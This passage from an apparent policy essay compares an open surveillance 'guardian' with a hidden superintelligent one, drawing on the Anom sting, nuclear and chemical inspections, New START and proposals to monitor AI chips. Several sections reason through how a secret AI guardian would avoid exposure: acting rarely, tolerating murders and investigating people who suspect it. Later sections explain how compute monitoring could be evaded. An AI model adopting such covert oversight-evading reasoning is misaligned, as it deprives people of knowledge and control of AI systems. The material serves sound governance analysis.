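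The call is useful because most innocent people can explain themselves. A man with a sheet of glass and a battery can show the officer the window he is mending. If 99 per cent of the innocent people cleared themselves this way and none of the dangerous ones did, 82,000 innocent people would remain. The chance that a remaining suspect was dangerous would rise from one in a thousand to about one in eleven. The police could then visit all of them.

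A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than the programs in this example, perhaps far fewer. But it would still have to judge some people early, when innocent and dangerous projects look much alike.

### The same system without the tag

If the Panopticon is secret, nobody can wear a tag. The guardian has to use sensors that people already carry or have at home, such as phones and doorbells, or hide new ones. It also loses an important advantage of Bostrom's system, in which people have to wear the tag, so a missing signal is itself suspicious. If a man leaves his phone in a drawer and goes to the garage, a hidden guardian cannot tell whether he is hiding something or forgot it. To cover the garage as well as a tag would, the guardian needs a sensor there too, which he might find.

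The hidden guardian also cannot call the 8.2 million people its programs flag to ask what they are doing. It has to settle each case by looking further, for instance at what the person has bought and told his friends. A superintelligence could do this quickly and might reach better answers than an officer would, but in an open system a ten-minute conversation would have been enough for most of these people. Every innocent person the hidden guardian investigates loses more privacy, and none of them can object.

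Secrecy would also remove most of the safeguards. The random citizens could not review feeds from a system they did not know about, and the independent parties whose permission is supposed to be required would have to be told about it. Only the guardian's own restraint would remain, and no one else would know whether it was still blurring the pictures.

Some benefits of surveillance depend on people knowing about it. In *Xprize founder Peter Diamandis says humans behave better*, Constantin (2026) reports the entrepreneur's argument that people behave better when someone is watching them. If he is right, this works only if they know or at least suspect that they are being watched, as Bentham's prisoners did. A secret system would also lose much of the saving that Bostrom hoped for, because it could neither deter ordinary thieves nor provide evidence against them in court. But people can resist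 surveillance they know about. Constantin mentions cities that have covered surveillance cameras with trash bags.

Secrecy is much less of a drawback when dealing with the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom thinks deterrence would be inadequate against people who are willing to die, even if they were certain to get caught. A watcher trying only to intercept them loses little by hiding, and may gain if they take fewer precautions. Surveillance is also unlikely to make people bland and cautious if they do not know about it.

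A hidden Panopticon also has to pay attention to more of what people say. When people discuss whether an AI secretly runs the world, it has to work out whether they have any evidence, while an open system can ignore such conversations. If only one person in a thousand seriously suspected a hidden guardian, it would have another 8.2 million people to follow, a thousand times the number of dangerous people. It would have to check them all, though almost all would be wrong about the details or right by accident, like the novelist Leffingwell.

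### Anom

Police forces have run a secret system of this kind on a much smaller scale. In 2018 American authorities shut down Phantom Secure, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. A distributor of such phones was developing a replacement called Anom, and offered it to the FBI hoping for a lighter sentence. The FBI and the Australian Federal Police had a hidden master key built into the encryption. The key was attached to each message, so the police could decrypt and store a copy. An FBI agent described the arrangement in an affidavit that a court in San Diego unsealed in June 2021.

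The first 50 or so Anom phones went to users in Australia, and the affidavit states that all of them used the phones for crime. The number of active Anom users rose from about 3,000 to about 9,000 within weeks after American prosecutors charged the head of a competitor, Sky Global, in March 2021.

When the operation ended that June, the Justice Department reported that criminals had bought more than 12,000 phones and used them in over 100 countries. The FBI had collected 27 million messages. Police around the world had made more than 800 arrests and acted on more than 100 threats to life. Australian police counted 20 threats to kill in Australia.

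These results show that secret surveillance can save lives, but Anom had a large advantage over the Panopticon because its customers had selected themselves. The phones could not make ordinary calls, and people generally had to know a criminal to get one. The police were therefore reading the messages of about one person in 650,000. Nearly all of these users had something to hide, so false alarms were a minor problem. Somebody planning to build easy nukes alone in a garage would have had no reason to buy an Anom phone.

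Anom's surveillance was also secret only from its users. Courts in Australia and a third country authorized the interception. The FBI did not read outgoing messages from phones in the United States; Australian police checked them for threats to life instead. After June 2021, defendants in several countries went to court to dispute the use of their messages as evidence. People stopped by a hidden guardian would never be able to challenge its surveillance in court.

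### Acting on what the watcher knows

The police reading Anom messages had to decide what to do when they learned of a planned murder. They could warn the target or stop the gunman's car on some pretext. But if only two people knew about the plan and had discussed it only on their phones, those two would wonder how the police had found out. A smuggler who lost one shipment might suspect an informer, but after losing several he would start to suspect the phone. Anyone he wrongly blamed for informing could also get hurt.

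British commanders faced the same difficulty with Ultra. When decrypted messages gave them the position of an enemy convoy in the Mediterranean, they often sent a reconnaissance aircraft over it before attacking, so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them. The cover story worked because aircraft do find ships, but it is much harder to invent a reason for the police to visit a particular garage on the afternoon when it matters.

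Anom came close to exposure in another way. In March 2021 an anonymous blogger who had tested one of the phones called the product a scam and wrote that the phone was in contact with a suspicious number of servers in countries that share intelligence with America. The post later disappeared, and criminals went on buying the phones. The blogger had independently confirmed that something was wrong, as an engineer who examined a hidden guardian's sensors might, but too few people paid attention.

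The FBI also did not need the secret to last. The third country's court order was due to expire on 7 June 2021. According to the affidavit, one aim of the operation was to shake criminals' confidence in encrypted phones, which required the FBI to reveal what it had done. A hidden guardian would have to keep its secret through every intervention it made.

If each intervention independently has a chance *r* of exposing the guardian, the chance that it stays hidden through *n* interventions is

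(1 − *r*)^*n*.

If each intervention carried a 1 per cent risk of exposure, a guardian that acted on 100 threats, roughly the number in Anom, would have a 37 per cent chance of staying hidden. To have a 90 per cent chance after stopping 8,200 dangerous people once each, it would have to keep the risk per intervention below about one in 78,000. If it also intervened against all 8.2 million people flagged by mistake, even a risk of one in a million would leave it with only about a one in 3,600 chance of staying hidden.

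A hidden guardian therefore has a strong reason to intervene as rarely as possible, which is good for the innocent people it leaves alone. But it must watch all of them more closely to be sure it can leave them alone. An open guardian could act on weaker evidence because it could apologize afterwards.

A hidden guardian would also have to allow a great deal of harm. More than 400,000 people are murdered every year, and a guardian with sensors in most homes would foresee many of these killings. If it stopped them all, people would soon notice that murder attempts kept failing without explanation. To stay secret, it would have to let most of them happen, including some that an open guardian could have prevented by speaking to the killer through his tag.

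## Nuclear and chemical inspections: checking what has been declared

Nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which very few places can produce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, can therefore inspect places instead of people. If bombs were easy to make, a guardian would have to watch everybody. According to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 checks a year at some 1,300 facilities, which is one facility for every six million people.

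The system starts with governments reporting their own nuclear material under published rules, so none of the watching serves to keep the inspectorate secret.

### How inspectors keep track of plutonium

Most countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA and report what they ship, receive and use. Inspectors compare these reports with the records at each plant, count the items and measure some of them. They put seals on containers they have checked, and if a seal is unbroken on the next visit, they may not need to measure the contents again. Cameras film storage areas between visits. Inspectors also wipe surfaces and send the dust to a laboratory, because a few particles can show what kind of uranium a plant has handled. The agency calls these checks safeguards.

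The IAEA plans its checks around the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture. The glossary also estimates that turning stolen plutonium metal into metal parts for a bomb would take about 7 to 10 days, while low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months, so inspectors need to check plutonium more often.

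Where a plant handles powders and liquids, inspectors cannot simply count items. They work out

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material is almost never zero. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the error could be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if no one has stolen anything. Such a plant therefore needs cameras and frequent visits as well as good bookkeeping.

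If the figures do not match, inspectors ask the operator to explain and may measure again. There is usually an innocent reason. If a government cannot or will not provide one, the agency's board can report the case to the United Nations Security Council. Governments also know how the inspectors work, which helps them cheat. The IAEA lists several methods, including falsifying records, installing dummy fuel, and borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave.

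The inspectors' surveillance is narrow but can be close. A camera over a storage pond runs day and night and films the technicians who walk past, but the inspectors have no reason to read the technicians' letters, the way the Manhattan Project's censors read mail at Los Alamos.

Inspection coverage also matches the danger poorly. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that the agency applies safeguards only at selected facilities in America, Russia, China, Britain and France. India, Israel and Pakistan accept them only on specified items. The countries that already have bombs are therefore among the least inspected, and an open guardian worried about catastrophe would have to make them among the most inspected.

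### Opening some of the containers

Inspectors save a great deal of work by checking a random sample. Suppose a store holds *n* containers of plutonium, someone has tampered with *k* of them, and an inspector opens *m* at random. The chance that she opens at least one of the bad ones is

1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) uses the same formula for auditing data, and *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) describes sampling of this kind as the basis of many verification systems, including the IAEA's.

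If someone has tampered with 5 of 100 containers and the inspector opens 45, the chance that she misses all five is

(55 × 54 × 53 × 52 × 51) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 4.6%.

So she has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If there is only one bad container, her chance falls to 45 per cent.

| Bad containers out of 100 | Chance of finding at least one by opening 45 | Containers to open for a 95% chance |
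|---|---|---|
| 20 | over 99.99% | 13 |
| 5 | 95.4% | 45 |
| 2 | 70% | 78 |
| 1 | 45% | 95 |

The significant quantity determines which row applies. If each container holds 1.6 kg of plutonium, a thief has to empty five to get the significant quantity of 8 kg, and opening 45 containers is enough for the inspector. If each held 8 kg, the thief would need only one, and the inspector would have to open 95. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the IAEA chooses its samples this way, to find at least one defective item when enough are defective to add up to a significant quantity.

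A thief could instead take 5 per cent of the material from every container. Any container the inspector opened would then be missing material, but she would notice only if she could measure its contents precisely. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks on many items with precise measurements on a few.

Sampling works for plutonium because a thief needs several kilograms of it to build a bomb. A single vial of an engineered virus might start an epidemic, and one rival superintelligence might end civilization. A guardian, hidden or open, would have to check nearly every place that could hold either one.

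### Why people who expect checks need fewer of them

Inspectors can also prevent cheating that they would probably not have caught. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives a simple model of this. Suppose that, compared with obeying the rules, cheating gains a government *g* if nobody notices and costs it *L* if inspectors catch it. If they would catch it with probability *p*, cheating does not pay as long as

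*p* × *L* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *g*, or equivalently *p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*).

If the loss is as large as the gain, a 50 per cent chance of detection is enough. In the store where a thief needs five containers, the inspector reaches that chance by opening 13. If the loss is nine times the gain, she needs a 10 per cent chance and can get it by opening three.

A hidden inspector deters nobody, because a government that has never heard of her behaves as if *p* were zero. She has to catch the thieves whom an announced check would have deterred, so she must open 45 containers to be 95 per cent sure of catching each one. In this example, secrecy more than triples the number of containers she has to open, not counting the work of watching people to protect the secret.

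If everybody obeys the rules, inspections seem useless, and false alarms make them worse than useless. An inspector is then tempted to skip some, and a government that expects this may start to cheat. Avenhaus shows that announcing her strategy in advance also lets the inspector break this cycle, provided that people believe her.

The inspector should be careful about what she announces, though. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has a fixed number of visits and can catch a violation only if she visits while it is happening. The government can count her visits. Suppose she has one visit left for the next two months, and the government would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by getting away with a violation. By von Stengel's formula, she should use the visit in the first month with a probability of only one third, because using it then leaves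 the second month unguarded. If she can commit to this plan, the government obeys for as long as she has a visit left. An open guardian would do better to publish the chance of an inspection each month than a yearly quota that could run out.

The inequality is hard to apply. The IAEA counts deterrence among its aims but admits that nobody can really quantify it. Deterrence also works only on people with something to lose. For Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, *L* is close to zero, so the required probability is close to 100 per cent.

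### Counting warheads under New START

The inspected party also has reasons to dislike inspections. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could help distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

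By 2010 America and Russia had agreed to give each other much more access. Their New START treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads, on at most 700 missiles and bombers. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, every missile had its own identifying mark, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled one left the factory at Votkinsk. Each side could make 18 short-notice visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places that held only undeployed missiles and launchers.

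At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could put covers over the warheads, so the inspectors learned how many there were but not what they looked like. This is a simple, physical form of the structured transparency that Bostrom hoped for.

*The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) lists 328 inspections, 25,449 notifications and 42 data exchanges under the treaty up to February 2023, or about 78 notifications for every inspection. Most of the system consisted of governments reporting on themselves, and the inspections gave them a reason to report honestly.

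Sampling suited this treaty well. Suppose Russia had 400 missiles and had secretly put extra warheads on 40 of them. Ten visits, each to a different missile chosen at random, would have had about a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 40. If Russia had overloaded only one missile, the chance would have been 2.5 per cent, but a few extra warheads would have made little difference to the balance between two arsenals of that size.

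### When the inspected party stops cooperating

The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When America tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites, complaining that travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of America. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation.

Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. In September 2022 Russia had declared 1,549 warheads, one below the New START limit. The State Department was "unable to make a determination" that Russia had kept to the limit throughout that year, according to the Arms Control Association, though American officials thought it was probably still under the limit at the end of the year. NTI's *The End of New START* adds that two more annual reports were also inconclusive, and that America never detected Russia going far beyond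 the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Later that month an American official told reporters that the two countries had not informally agreed to keep to it, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

War ended most inspections in Iran. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and America later joined. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

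Iran has also not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, so if it lets inspectors back in, they will have to find the material before they can measure it. The agency's last estimate was about 440 kg, enriched to up to 60 per cent, which would be more than ten significant quantities. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before the board's November meeting. Four Western governments complained that the agency had lost its "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and film that lets inspectors know where material is without measuring it again.

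Iran's ambassador to the agency replied that holding Iran responsible for this confused cause and effect and blamed the victim instead of the aggressor, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, but the argument deserves some weight. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that another war began in February 2026 and further damaged nuclear sites. A government that expects more bombing has an obvious reason not to disclose where its nuclear facilities are. Likewise, people will tell an open guardian what they have only if they trust it not to use the information against them for some other purpose.

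### What Iraq left off the list

Iraq let inspectors in and still deceived them. It had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. IAEA inspectors visited regularly and found the declared material in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the American Congress, says the war's aftermath highlighted the limitations of safeguards.

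The formula used earlier for Flerov's missing papers explains why the visits gave so little warning. Suppose inspectors would find the declared material in order 98 per cent of the time if Iraq had no secret programme, and 95 per cent of the time if it had one. The two figures are close because a country with a secret source of uranium can leave its declared uranium alone. Finding the material in order should therefore barely change anyone's view of whether Iraq had a secret programme.

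In 1993 the IAEA began to look for ways to check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. This work led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which countries can add to their existing safeguards agreements. A country that accepts it tells the agency about much more, including uranium mines, some imports and exports, and where it keeps certain kinds of waste. Inspectors can visit more places, often with a day's notice, or two hours' if already on the site. They also compare the government's declarations with satellite images, trade records and scientific papers.

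The agency responded to Iraq by watching more widely. But if a country is more open about all its nuclear activities and the agency finds no sign of undeclared ones, it can reduce the checks at some declared plants. Trading openness for fewer checks is possible only when those being watched know what would satisfy the watcher.

The Soviet Union hid a larger programme under the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975. The treaty bans developing and producing germ weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet government helped to draft it, and at about the same time set up Biopreparat, an organization that employed tens of thousands of people and posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Western experts argued for years about whether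 to believe them. British intelligence did not learn how big the programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected.

Routine inspections might not have exposed Biopreparat. Daley points out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and that the building around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. He also blames ordinary politics for the fact that the convention still has no standing inspection system. Even so, Soviet officials would have had more to hide if inspectors had been visiting. When British and American experts toured some of the institutes in 1991, their hosts denied everything, but the visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive.

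### The chemical inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has included measures against undeclared activity from the start. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has about 100 inspectors, who routinely visit declared sites. Any member country can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, including at undeclared sites. The accused government can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over what the inspectors see, but it may not refuse the inspection. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council, within 12 hours, can stop it.

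No country has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in nearly thirty years, although Syria gave them several reasons to. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, which other countries helped to destroy. The OPCW later blamed the Syrian government for two attacks with the nerve agent sarin in 2017, three years after the declared stockpile was gone. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that Syria had either kept some sarin or made more.

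After another chemical attack, in April 2018, America and its allies bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for a challenge inspection instead. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that governments don't request these inspections partly because they are unwilling to formally accuse a country that a great power protects, as Russia protected Syria. An accuser also risks looking foolish if the accused country has cleaned up before the inspectors arrive.

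Great-power protection also changes the sum for the cheat. Suppose a government that inspectors catch suffers only with probability *s*, and otherwise keeps what it gained. The condition for deterrence becomes

*p* ≥ *g* / (*s* × (*g* + *L*)).

If the gain and the loss are equal and *s* is 40 per cent, inspectors would need a 125 per cent chance of catching the cheat, which is impossible, so more watching cannot make up for the lack of consequences.

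The Syrian stocks were found only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In January 2026, after waiting until the journey was safe, an OPCW team visited a military base that held undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026). In May the organization reported dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). The new Syrian authorities had supported the search.

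An open guardian would have an advantage here because it could order an inspection without waiting for a government to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a future AI treaty to do something similar, with unusual patterns of computing triggering inspections automatically. The guardian could also make sure that cheats faced consequences. But people it wrongly accused would have no powerful ally to protect them, so they would need some other way to appeal.

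### Looking for what nobody has declared

Inspectors can confirm that everything a country declared is there, but to be sure that the country has nothing else, they have to search beyond the declared sites. An open guardian would have to search beyond declarations too, and it could not limit that search to people who had agreed to cooperate.

Declarations make that search much smaller, however. If a satellite picture shows a large building with heavy security and its own power supply, an analyst can check the list of declared sites and investigate only if the building isn't listed. A hidden guardian has no such list and must work out what every suspicious building is for.

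Public rules also make it easier to decide whether somebody has done wrong. The IAEA calls an activity undeclared if a country had to report it and did not. An inspector who finds a secret enrichment hall does not need to know whether the engineers meant to build a bomb, because failing to report the hall already breaks the rules. A hidden guardian has announced no rules, so it has to judge intentions, which may require reading the engineers' messages.

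Outsiders can also help. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak, and the IAEA went to look. Pasechnik knew his government had promised not to do the work he was doing. People like these can report a violation because they know the rule exists and whom to tell. A hidden guardian has to discover for itself violations that a worried employee might report to an open one.

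Publicity also helps cheats, and how much more an inspectorate must watch as a result depends mainly on the technology. A secret enrichment programme needs uranium and unusual equipment, so the IAEA can monitor mines and exports and leave most of the population alone. Biological weapons can be made from a small starter culture with ordinary laboratory supplies. To be equally confident about those, an inspectorate would have to search universities, hospitals, vaccine factories, breweries and perhaps some home kitchens.

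## AI chips or AI researchers: what an open guardian would monitor

An open guardian can watch for a rival superintelligence by counting chips, much as nuclear inspectors count plutonium, as long as the most capable AI systems need thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. This gives it a much shorter list of places to start with than a guardian worried about engineered viruses, which might have to inspect breweries. If better methods let people build the same AI with fewer chips, the open guardian will have to pay more attention to the people who invent those methods.

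### Why chips are a chokepoint

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. The institute is an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three factories can use the process behind most AI chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. However, China is building its own supply chain and already produces some notable AI chips.

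The chips are also expensive and use a lot of electricity. The usual unit of comparison is Nvidia's H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each uses up to 700 watts, so a data centre with 100,000 can draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is enough for more than 50,000 American homes.

Scher and his colleagues think a data centre of that size is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and think finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Sixteen chips use about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

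The number of chips a project needs is

*C* / (*u* × *s* × *t*),

where *C* is the total number of operations, *s* is the top speed of one chip, *u* is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, and *t* is the time available. At half of top speed, a project that wanted to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days would need about 23,400 H100s. An open guardian could find a building like that without reading anyone's letters.

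### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and his colleagues drafted a complete treaty that would forbid superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead it. Its main limits concern training, the process of adjusting an AI's internal numbers until it performs well. Using more computing operations in training generally produces a more capable AI, so the draft uses the number of operations as a rough measure of danger.

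| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |

For a project in the middle band, the developer would have to hand over its code and data for review and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, would have to approve the training in writing. The upper limit would rule out training a model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using these models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations.

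Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. At half of top speed, 16 of these chips perform

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15

operations a second. They would pass 10^22 operations in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years. Training with 8-bit numbers runs twice as fast on an H100, which halves both times. Someone with 16 chips in a garage could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but would have to keep going for years to reach the banned level.

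Governments would have 120 days to move larger groups of chips into declared sites and list them. They would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until its destruction had been certified under supervision. Inspectors could use cameras and power meters at the sites. They could also limit the speed of the cables between chips, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished AI does. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

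The draft bans more than anyone can easily find. By the formula above, about 234 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 100 days. That many chips would have cost around $7 million in 2025, and Scher and his colleagues doubt that agencies could spot a cluster of that size from outside. The draft therefore also relies on sales records, the police, interviews with technicians who build data centres, and informants.

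A second weakness is that every member of the treaty's executive council would have to approve an inspection of a suspicious site. A country would then have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council would start with only two members, America and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, it takes a large majority to stop an inspection.

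As a last resort, the draft would let countries sabotage a forbidden project or destroy its chips. As soon as security allowed, a country that did so would have to publish a statement of its targets, its purpose and what would make it stop. Engineers whose cooling system had failed could then read why, and would not need to investigate.

### Six ways to check, three of which rely on people

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, examines how rival countries could check each other's compliance. Inspectors must confirm that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is, and that there is no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. The paper covers projects that use thousands of chips for months, and proposes six layers of checks.

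| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Buyers may not trust the supplier, and owners may have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters show how much computing took place, and trusted computers repeat part of it | Several technical problems remain unsolved |
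| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people can lie without getting caught |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The first three layers monitor machines, and the last three rely on people. Baker and colleagues think the people-based layers could be ready soonest, because whistleblowing needs no new technology. A determined government could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. So an inspectorate set up today to monitor chips would depend heavily on what it could learn from the people who run them.

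The paper describes the layers as largely independent. If each layer has an even chance of missing a violation and all six are independent, they all miss it one time in 64. But a government that staffs a secret project only with loyal officers makes whistleblowing, interviews and spying less effective at once. If those three always fail together, all six layers miss the violation one time in 16.

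Baker's team also worry about abuse. They would leave ordinary users alone by checking only large-scale computing, and they would require several parties to approve any enforcement built into the hardware. They mention that better lie detectors might improve interviews but that governments could misuse them.

### What America tracks now

American policy in late 2026 deals mostly with where chips go, mainly to keep the best ones away from China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies from evading export limits by renting chips in third countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* (2026). CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that exporters and data centres must now investigate who owns or controls their customers. Sales to Indonesia,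 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences, because the department thinks buyers there are more likely than most to pass chips on.

Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet passed this one. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), an AI safety advocate gave at least a couple of the measures under discussion up to a 65 per cent chance of passing.

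The act as drafted offers three ways to check on a chip: visits to the building, a statement from the chip's owner, or a signal from the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) calls the signal the toughest option. One way to use the signal is to time it. If a chip answers a server within a hundredth of a second, it must be within 1,500 km, because light travels about 3,000 km in that time and the signal has to go both ways. This works only if another machine cannot answer in the chip's place. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it.

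Visits are a weaker option if the owner can predict them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that a March version of the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which would give owners time to move chips before the auditors arrive. She says she has no legal expertise, but the inspection games described earlier support her point.

Nvidia has also acted without waiting for the law. On 30 November it announced that companies outside America that rent out its chips must install software that can track the chips for American government audits.

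None of these measures would let an inspector determine whether a chip in a permitted country was training a superintelligence. The Chip Security Act covers only chips that leave the United States, so it would not help anyone watch the American companies that build many of the most capable models.

America and China have only begun to discuss the subject. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on AI, with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note that the two presidents ended their September summit without a formal agreement on AI. Scher and colleagues'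 draft treaty would put American inspectors in Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors in American ones, but they accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

### When the same AI needs fewer chips

Even a perfect system for tracking chips would become less useful over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AIs with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a task that takes 10^24 operations today will take 10^22 after

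ln(100) / ln(*r*)

years. Scher's team use a threefold fall each year, which they take from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues based on past progress. At that rate the task crosses from the banned level to the unmonitored one in about 4.2 years.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years to go from 10^24 to 10^22 operations |
|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2.0 |
| Threefold | 4.2 |
| Twofold | 6.6 |
| 1.2-fold | 25 |

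The rule about 16 chips would begin to fail sooner. In one year those chips can perform about 2.5 × 10^23 operations, a quarter of the banned amount. After 15 months of threefold annual progress, that would be enough to match an AI that originally took 10^24 operations. After 4.2 years, a government would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to about a sixth of one to keep the same four-year safety margin. A sixth of a chip is roughly as fast as a good gaming graphics card.

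Scher and his colleagues expect that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor all of them, and think it would be wrong to try. An open guardian would then face the same problem as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, because millions of people would have the dangerous material at home.

The timing is very uncertain because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence needs. The draft sets its limit at 10^24 partly on the expectation that AIs below it will be safe with the methods of 2025. If a superintelligence would take 10^28 operations today, threefold yearly progress would bring that down to 10^22 in 12.6 years. But progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly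 two years of average progress. A guardian that watched only chips might have had no warning of it.

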